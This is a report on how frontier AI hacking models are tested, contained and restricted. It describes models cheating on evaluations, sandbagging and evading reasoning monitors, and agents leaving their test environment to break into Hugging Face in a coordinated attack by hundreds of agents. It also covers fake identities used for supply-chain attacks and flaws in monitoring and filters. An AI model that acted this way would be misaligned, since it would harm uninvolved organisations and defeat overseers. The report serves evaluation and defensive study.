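It is harder to say how much difference defenders would have made. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run lasted long enough for a bank's security staff to notice it and disconnect the affected machines. A hotel with nobody on duty overnight might notice nothing until morning. The objection that a test has no defenders therefore applies more to large, careful organisations than to small ones, which often have none either.

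Zero Energy was also a small network, tidier than most real ones, with no real users and no forgotten old equipment. Some of those differences could make real companies easier to attack. The range also lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on for logins and security. AISI warned that the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

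### Scores that depend on the budget

One way to avoid a saturated test is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete instead of its percentage score. AISI estimates how long human experts need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, instead of almost threefold.

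Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* cautions that this may have been a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

The February estimate also depended on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the February limit, the model would almost certainly have run out of tokens before it finished, and AISI would have recorded a failure. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's token limit as much as the model's ability, and a determined attacker can set a higher limit.

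### Models that look for the answer

A model can also capture a flag without doing what the tester meant to measure. It might search the internet for a published solution, or attack the software that runs the test and read the answer there. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through actions outside the task or against its rules. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

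AISI used a language model to review records of its cyber tests and found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat 14.1% of the time. The measured rates are minimums, since the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the behaviour depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

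In one case AISI set up a test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off AISI's security alarms and failed.

Successful cheating would make a model look more skilled at the task than it is. Asking models whether they cheated does not reliably catch it, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore read the records of the tests whose results it publishes. They believe that no model got a published score by cheating, but they may have missed kinds of cheating they don't know how to recognise. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of Sol by METR, a research group that tests AI models.

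Test designers can make cheating harder. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to check whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and SEC-bench Pro compares the model's result on the flawed program with its result on repaired versions. These checks protect the score, but an attempt to cheat can also show hacking ability, as when a model breaks into the testing software instead of solving the puzzle.

A model could also appear safer than it is by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being noticed, it evaded the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this without instructions, and sandbagging is unlikely to have distorted Astra's rating because its scores were high. Sandbagging is a greater concern when a developer relies on a low score to rule out a dangerous ability.

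### What outside testers add

OpenAI defines the High and Critical ratings, runs many of the tests and decides which rating to give. It has an interest in giving a lower rating because it could then sell the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. It may also gain from giving a higher one, since that is publicity for how powerful the model is. OpenAI gave Astra the rating that meant more work and delay, but customers and governments should not have to rely on the company's good judgement every time.

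Irregular and AISI make that judgement easier to check. Irregular's results are evidence of a large improvement from Sol to Astra, though Astra solved none of the Elite challenges. This doesn't contradict the Critical rating, since OpenAI's definition doesn't require a model to defeat every target. But anyone who read only OpenAI's announcement might have overestimated Astra.

AISI can compare models from different companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, on the same network, whereas each developer normally chooses its own tests and settings. AISI and its American counterpart also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking ability, which Moonshot's own tests could not have shown as convincingly.

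Outside testers still depend on developers for early access to models and permission to switch off their filters. AISI says it switches off filters, and sometimes lets models use the open internet, to measure what they can really do. These conditions are dangerous, and AISI has had its own incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations.

Outside testers can also publish their results too late for customers to read before a model's release. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it, but published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI could have used the findings in deciding whether to release the model.

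Reports of real attacks are another check on what the scores imply. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an NCSC warning that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no new abilities. The increase came from faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of ordinary attacks, which a model can carry out while far below the Critical threshold.

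## Keeping a hacking model inside its test environment and its authorised targets

To measure the most a model can do, testers have to switch off the safeguards that would stop it from trying. If a filter blocked every request for an exploit, the score would mainly show how well the filter worked. With the safeguards off, a skilled hacking agent has little to hold it back, so the test environment has to contain it. The designers may have built that environment before anyone knew how good the model was at finding flaws.

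A completely sealed environment would be safer, because every open connection gives the model another possible way out. But it would also be less realistic, because human attackers download tools and look things up. In an account of outside evaluations, OpenAI reports that AISI gave models live internet access in one test partly to make it more realistic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but it had chosen the test, set the conditions and was responsible for monitoring the agents.

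OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that, to measure the models' full hacking ability, it had deliberately reduced their refusals of hacking requests and switched off the filters it uses for customers. The company's later technical report adds that the agents also ran without two protections that its products have: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

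OpenAI could have monitored the model closely during the test, because a monitor that alerts a person would not spoil the score as a filter that blocks exploits would. It already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had mostly used it on its staff's coding agents. OpenAI says the broader monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, although the incident is easier to catch now that OpenAI has studied it.

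OpenAI also missed earlier warnings, and it learned of the attack on Hugging Face after the victim did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service |
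| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI pointed to ExploitGym, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face |
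| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

OpenAI therefore took about a week to discover what its agents had done, and four days to link them to an attack that was already public. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Alerts may also be harder to interpret during a hacking test, because an agent attacking something may be doing what the testers asked. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

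### What it cost other organisations

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It used an open-weight model to study more than 17,000 recorded events after the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests.

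OpenAI investigated and found that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. The agents had also entered accounts on four other services, using two of the accounts to support the attack and only reading data in the other two. They also targeted an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud company, though Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

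None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. If Mara had caused similar damage while testing the hotel's booking site, she could not have excused it by saying she was only trying to pass an exam.

OpenAI then retired the research model. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models and had locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. The next day it shut down another version from the same family, which it had found after the first shutdown.

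### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

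In its first account, OpenAI said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for tasks they had not solved as intended. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

The review was narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, so they did not investigate the warnings in May or the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded several important questions:

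- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- whether the planned repairs would be enough.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except for removals they point out, including information about how it had trained and used the research model. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of Sol, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

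Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to study, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had Sol agents do most of the reading, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand but think they probably missed some errors.

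They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had retired it and blocked access to it. This made another escape less likely but the first one harder to explain. They could read what the model had done, but could not test how it would behave with a solvable task or stricter instructions.

METR had called for much wider access a few weeks earlier. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI did let the reviewers question nine researchers in some depth and read the agents' unedited reasoning, which is more than outsiders usually get.

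### A bad test or a bad model

Some of the evidence suggests that OpenAI had built a bad test, because many agents had tasks they could not solve. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the task specifies. OpenAI found that 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. It had also let some agents work for far longer than its customers can, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join in.

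OpenAI's later experiments also support the view that the conditions mostly caused the models' behaviour. When it ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from Codex, its coding product, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. If so, developers should remove impossible tasks and build stronger environments, and customers using Sol with its normal safeguards would have little reason to worry.

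The badly built environment explains how the agents were able to leave, but not why they did. They had been told to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents in contact with the others around the height of the attack quickly joined it.

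OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by getting around a restriction when the intended method did not work, which made them more likely to do so again. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, this became more common over time. The problem also extended beyond the two models that attacked Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. If training was the main cause, stronger environments would only delay the next incident, and the same behaviour could appear wherever a customer gives an agent a hard task and broad access.

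Other incidents suggest that the problem goes beyond one bad test. The Decoder reports that METR, in a study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had documented 44 earlier cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. Some left their test environments, and others invented results. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* adds that the day before OpenAI admitted its role, it had described pausing a different unreleased model that had left its environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

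In its technical report, OpenAI accepts parts of both explanations and calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may have been rare, but OpenAI's own records show that one part of it, the models' habit of getting around restrictions, had been growing during training.

Suppose the hotel promised to pay Mara only if she found a certain kind of flaw, and the booking software had no such flaw. That contract would tempt her to cheat. If the software maker had also left its office unlocked, she could go in to look for something useful. Most testers would still report that they had found nothing. The hotel should write a better contract and the maker should lock its door, but neither would want to hire a tester who went in.

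Either a sound environment or a well-behaved model would have been enough to protect Hugging Face, which is a good reason for a laboratory to work on both. A customer using a cyber model has less choice, because the model may have to work on a live network. An agent testing the hotel's booking site needs a connection to it, and the site is connected to the payment provider. The customer can block some routes, but much depends on whether the agent stays within its authorised targets.

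### Obedience as a separate property

Obedience to authorised scope means staying within it even when going further would help with the task. It is separate from skill, since a hacker of any ability may respect every limit or attack the wrong company. It also differs from willingness to help, since GPT-5.6-Cyber could agree to almost any request from Mara and then enter the payment provider's systems while carrying it out.

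A weak model can easily look obedient if testers count only successful escapes, because its failed attempts to leave its environment won't be recorded as violations. A stronger model with the same tendencies will then appear less obedient. Testers should therefore count all attempts. They also need to check that the model still does its work, because a model that did nothing would also have no recorded violations.

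After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that count how often a model tries to break into targets it has no permission to touch. It added these tempting targets, called honeypots, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to get into them in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks properly. Astra was also the better hacker, so a more skilled model isn't necessarily less obedient.

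In a similar comparison that OpenAI published, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside the authorised scope in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to stay within scope, did so in 0.07%.

Over 100,000 tasks, there would be about 5,510 violations at the older rate and about 70 at the newer one. Even 70 could matter a great deal if one of them involved a hospital. If each task carried the same independent risk, a security company would have about an even chance of at least one violation after 1,000 tasks with GPT-6 Cyber, or after about a dozen with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

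Rates this low are also hard to measure. If GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% rate came from a single violation, for example, that would imply about 1,400 runs. A 95% exact interval for one violation in 1,400 runs extends up to about 0.4%, or 400 violations in 100,000 tasks. Even a model that never strayed in 300 tests could have a true rate of about 1%.

### Why real use may be different

Differences in the work, as well as luck, can make a real rate differ from a measured one. In July the agents were more likely to stray when their tasks were harder and when they had longer to work. A company that gives GPT-6 Cyber week-long jobs may therefore see more violations per job than OpenAI did in its test, and one that uses it for quick checks may see fewer.

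Violations may also come in clusters. The calculation for 1,000 tasks treats them as independent, but in July agents encouraged one another, and about 700 joined a single attack. If that happened once in every million tasks and there were no other violations, the average rate would be about 0.07%. A company could then run the model for months without a violation before hundreds of agents misbehaved over one weekend.

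A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its results. OpenAI revised the document six days after publication to explain how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident, and to warn that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. A model could learn to avoid the kind of target that caused trouble in July and still misjudge one that looks different.

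Results from outside OpenAI were less reassuring. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that the system card also describes independent evaluations. In some of these, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software, to reach its target through software that others trust. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra did not mention these findings, but it did say that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Astra may well be much more obedient than Sol, but its record is not perfect.

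Scope can also be unclear. In the AISI test with live internet access, the instructions listed the simulated networks agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI meant everything outside the simulation to be off limits, but it did not tell the agents what they could do on the internet. Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network, and AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed. Mara's contract would have the same weakness if it named the booking site and the payment provider but left out the hotel's suppliers. She could ask the hotel before going further, but an agent working through the night may have nobody to ask, so it should treat anything unlisted as forbidden.

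Real use could also be safer than the tests. OpenAI's honeypot figures come from models without cyber safeguards, whereas customers normally use models with filters and monitors. Customers' tasks are also less likely to be impossible, although a hotel sets an impossible task without knowing it if it asks a model to find a serious flaw in a website that has none.

### Protections for Astra's development

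OpenAI strengthened its protections twice that summer, first after the Hugging Face incident and again in August, when it realised that Astra might reach the Critical rating. After pausing some training for two weeks, it resumed smaller experiments under stricter controls but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted a large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September.

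The protections covered Astra before release as well as after it:

- **Isolation.** High-risk work runs in separate virtual machines with two independent sets of network controls, so that one failure should not open a way out.
- **Security of the weights.** OpenAI encrypts copies of the model and restricts who can use them.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors that cover Astra's work as an agent examine its reasoning and actions and alert people who can stop the work.
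- **Tests before internal use.** A new version has to pass tests of its behaviour before OpenAI's staff can use it, and at first only some of them can.
- **Training.** OpenAI grades models more carefully for unsafe conduct and has set thresholds for stepping in when a training run goes wrong.

OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. If the alert is serious and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, staff had connected an alert with ExploitGym and let the run continue. Under the new rule, being unsure about the alert would have been a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

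Monitoring may become less dependable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating details. Astra also hid deliberate underperformance when told to, and it sometimes went undetected by the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. But some of that difference could come from misbehaviour the monitors missed, because Astra is less likely to reveal it in its reasoning.

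OpenAI uses similar monitors for Astra's customers. If a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who have built Astra into their own software, the task ends. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including security testing and long jobs. A tester who leaves an agent running overnight might return to a half-finished test, but that is much better than the agent moving on to someone else's network.

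## Giving the strongest models only to vetted users

An agent that stays within its authorised targets is still dangerous if its user lied about the authorisation. A thief could claim that a hotel had hired him to test its website, and his request for an exploit might match Mara's word for word. Developers can't tell from the request alone which of them is honest, so they use trusted access, which means giving a less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

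### What the checks involve

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical photo ID, such as a passport, and may ask for a live selfie. Its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, adds that an organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, verifies businesses, and OpenAI then checks whether they are suitable. Confirming users' identities doesn't show whether they are honest, but it makes anyone who misuses a model easier to find.

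Applicants also describe their work, and approval covers only certain kinds. Anthropic bans some activities for everyone, including extortion, mass destruction of data, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working. By default, a company can use its access for its own security but not for its customers'.

Attackers have a reason to steal approved accounts, so OpenAI requires individual users to register a hardware security key, a small device that proves who they are when they log in. Anthropic asks more of users as their access increases. Companies that want help with exploits must attest that they run background checks, control their testers' devices and restrict outgoing network connections, so Anthropic relies partly on them to report this truthfully.

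Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and people review the activity that its software flags. Some customers are exempt from data retention and can stay exempt for internal work. This protects their secrets but leaves investigators less to examine if something goes wrong.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion. Individuals can lose access at OpenAI if they turn off the required account security, and they then have to verify their identity again.

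### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, and in June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many of these worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintained software that governments and other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

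This design protects many people while approving only a few partners. If a partner fixes a flaw in the records software it sells to hospitals, the hospitals' patients are safer even though no hospital has used Mythos. But selecting partners by the damage an attack could do leaves out nearly everyone else, including the company that makes the hotel's booking software.

In August Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's benefits to defenders who could not use the model directly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model themselves. Anthropic therefore started working with security companies on products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a patch or an alert.

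Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, already worked this way. A business customer selects its own code, and the scanner returns possible flaws, severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve each patch, and the customer can't ask the scanner for an exploit. This design reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, because a list of flaws could still help a thief if other people run the same code.

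Other defenders have been able to apply for Mythos itself since October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. The program previously had a single tier, which gave access to less capable models.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI let defenders apply from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's programme with Anthropic's smaller, more restrictive rollout. OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria so that it would not decide arbitrarily who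 got access.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offered general models without the usual system-level safeguards, and Daybreak Red offered the cyber models. The colours come from the security industry, which calls defenders the blue team and authorised attackers the red team.

That division had ended by late November. Blue users still got fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI kept its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for customers without Red approval. OpenAI now restricts its most capable general models as well as the ones it trained for security work.

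Even organisations that already have Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. By default, it accepts automated requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards let Anthropic offer it to everyone. Vetted users can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

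Anthropic had introduced this arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. *Claude Fable 5*, by the security-testing company CovertSwarm, describes how separate AI systems checked each request to Fable 5. These systems sent any request that touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user they had done so.

With a single model, Anthropic can adjust the filters for each group of users without training a separate cyber model, but this approach relies more on the filters. GPT-5.6 Sol would still refuse nearly all advanced hacking requests if someone got past OpenAI's filters. Someone who got past Fable's filters would reach the same model that approved testers use, limited only by the model's remaining refusals.

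Restricting Mythos would also achieve little if Anthropic left its cheaper models unguarded. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, solved 67.6% of Irregular's long attack scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the previous restricted model. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to the public with filters.

The table summarises who can get what.

| Access | Who qualifies | What they receive | Main checks and limits |
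|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic chose because an attack on them could be catastrophic | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Anthropic's security requirements |
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Anthropic's top model with strong hacking safeguards | Filters |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with fewer blocks on incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws | Identity checks, data retention |
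| Anthropic Red Team Access | Testing firms, and companies' and governments' own testing teams | The same models for exploit development and authorised attacks | Proof of experience, background checks, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids | The same models for the highest-risk tests | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
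| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations doing authorised defensive work | Fewer refusals on some general models | Identity checks; hardware keys for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate review, central control of logins |

### Why filters block honest users

Anthropic said in October that the filters on its public models block most security work. Some of this blocking is deliberate, because a filter can't detect whether a user has permission from the system's owner. But even if a filter were meant to block only malicious requests, most of the people it blocked would be honest, because honest requests are so much more common.

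Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 100,000 requests and 1% of them are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones, so 84% of the requests it flags are legitimate. The other 50 malicious requests get through.

Even catching all 1,000 malicious requests would barely change this proportion, because 83% of the flagged requests would still be legitimate. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests instead of 5%, only about half of the flagged requests would be legitimate.

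Fable 5.2 seems to have improved in this way. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, most of the requests the new filters no longer block are harmless.

Vetting changes the calculation by removing many malicious users. If only 0.1% of vetted users' requests were malicious, the original filter would flag 95 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. About 98% of the flagged requests would then be legitimate, which is a good reason to loosen the filter for vetted users. However, each remaining malicious request could do more harm, because vetted users have fewer restrictions.

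False alarms also fall mostly on people who work in security, rather than evenly across users as in the example. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would divert fewer than 5% of sessions to the weaker model. CovertSwarm points out that an office worker would hardly notice this, but a security tester's whole job consists of such sessions.

### How Hugging Face's investigators were refused

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the intruder had done. They first sent the records to commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The records contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

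Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and used it to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the records, which included stolen credentials, never left the company.

Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that restrictions meant to make people safer may be having the opposite effect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been set up to refuse less, while safeguards kept the company from using some of the best models to investigate. Fable 5 would not even proofread Willison's article about the incident and switched him to a weaker model.

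The refusals did not stop the investigation, and nobody knows how much faster a stronger model would have made it. Hugging Face had the machines and expertise to run a large model itself. A small hotel chain would probably have had neither, and might have had to wait for outside help.

OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Daybreak Blue and Anthropic's Defense Access both cover incident response, but an organisation that applies after a break-in may get approval too late. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days, about as long as the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The models may still refuse some requests from approved users. An organisation that expects to need these models in an emergency should therefore apply beforehand and test them on realistic records.

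### A researcher working alone

Individuals can get approval quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) says one of Anthropic's models blocked their work in the morning and the company approved them that afternoon. But neither company normally gives individuals its higher tiers. An independent researcher like Loki, who hacked browsers at contests and reported the flaws to the browser makers, could get help analysing flaws but would probably need to apply through an organisation for help writing exploits.

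If Mara has registered her own testing firm, and the CVE record for the booking flaw credits the firm by name, Anthropic will accept the credit as evidence for Red Team Access. Without such a credit or a recognised accreditation, the firm would need at least two testers with security certificates.

Mara would also need separate approval to work for the hotel, because the hotel is a customer. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak users sell security services with their access, and it directs companies that want to do so to a partner programme.

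Asking applicants for a record of past work is reasonable because a record is harder to fake than good intentions. But this favours established firms over talented beginners, who have no record to show.

### A small hospital

A small hospital would have a good case for approval, since Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure. Its bigger problem may be a shortage of money and staff. Forrester argues in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that Mythos has widened the gap between organisations that can afford strong security and those that can't. It adds that falling prices may not help, because customers tend to use more as each unit gets cheaper.

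OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, which could help the hospital indirectly if it uses software that gets repaired.

Neither kind of credit pays for an engineer to install patches or replace old equipment. A hospital with one overworked technician would probably gain more from a supplier that has access to Mythos, or from a security product that gives the technician patches to approve, than from having its own account.

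### A firm in a rival country

A bank in a country that the US government considers a rival may have honest reasons for wanting to test its own systems. But an American developer may struggle to verify the bank's documents, and the local government might force the bank to share its access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve accounts where Daybreak is unavailable.

Refusing the bank leaves its customers less protected, but they still benefit when Glasswing partners repair software used worldwide. The bank and its government can also download a capable open-weight model, so the refusal denies them only the advantage of the strongest models.

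Even an approved user can lose access for political reasons. After the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5 and then lifted them, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for a set of US organisations. A foreign partner that passes every check may still worry about depending on a model when another country can cut off its access.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

A hardware key protects an account from a thief who has learned its password. But Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that a thief who takes over an open session may not need the key unless OpenAI checks it for every request.

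Programs that use a model automatically often identify themselves with an API key, a kind of password that a company stores on its computers. Until 15 December, Anthropic's Defense Access users can use keys that last up to seven days. After that, Anthropic won't allow API keys in that tier. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run through Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so someone who stole a seven-day key to a comparable model could fit in about ten such attacks before the key expired. Defense Access doesn't cover exploit development, which should make such attacks harder.

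An approved tester who turns dishonest is harder to catch because all their documents are genuine. With Red Team Access, writing exploits is part of the approved job, so a request for one would not look suspicious. Monitoring might show that the target had changed, but not whether the new target's owner had agreed.

Anthropic asks companies' and governments' own testing teams to self-certify that someone with authority over the systems approves each test.

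Limiting the number of users reduces this risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one vetted user in 1,000 turns dishonest each year. A team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one, while a programme with 300,000 users would have about 300 on average. Data retention could help investigators identify them, but perhaps only after an attack.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

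The best-documented failure of restricted access began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group in a private Discord chat channel had been using the model for two weeks. The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), one member's job with an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

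Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm the access, but a live demonstration to journalists is strong evidence that it happened.

The group appears to have entered through a supplier, without needing to fool anyone who vetted Glasswing partners, so a developer also has to vet and monitor the people who help it run the model. The group used the model regularly for two weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring either missed the group or failed to stop it. The group was apparently just curious, but a spy could have used the model for just as long.

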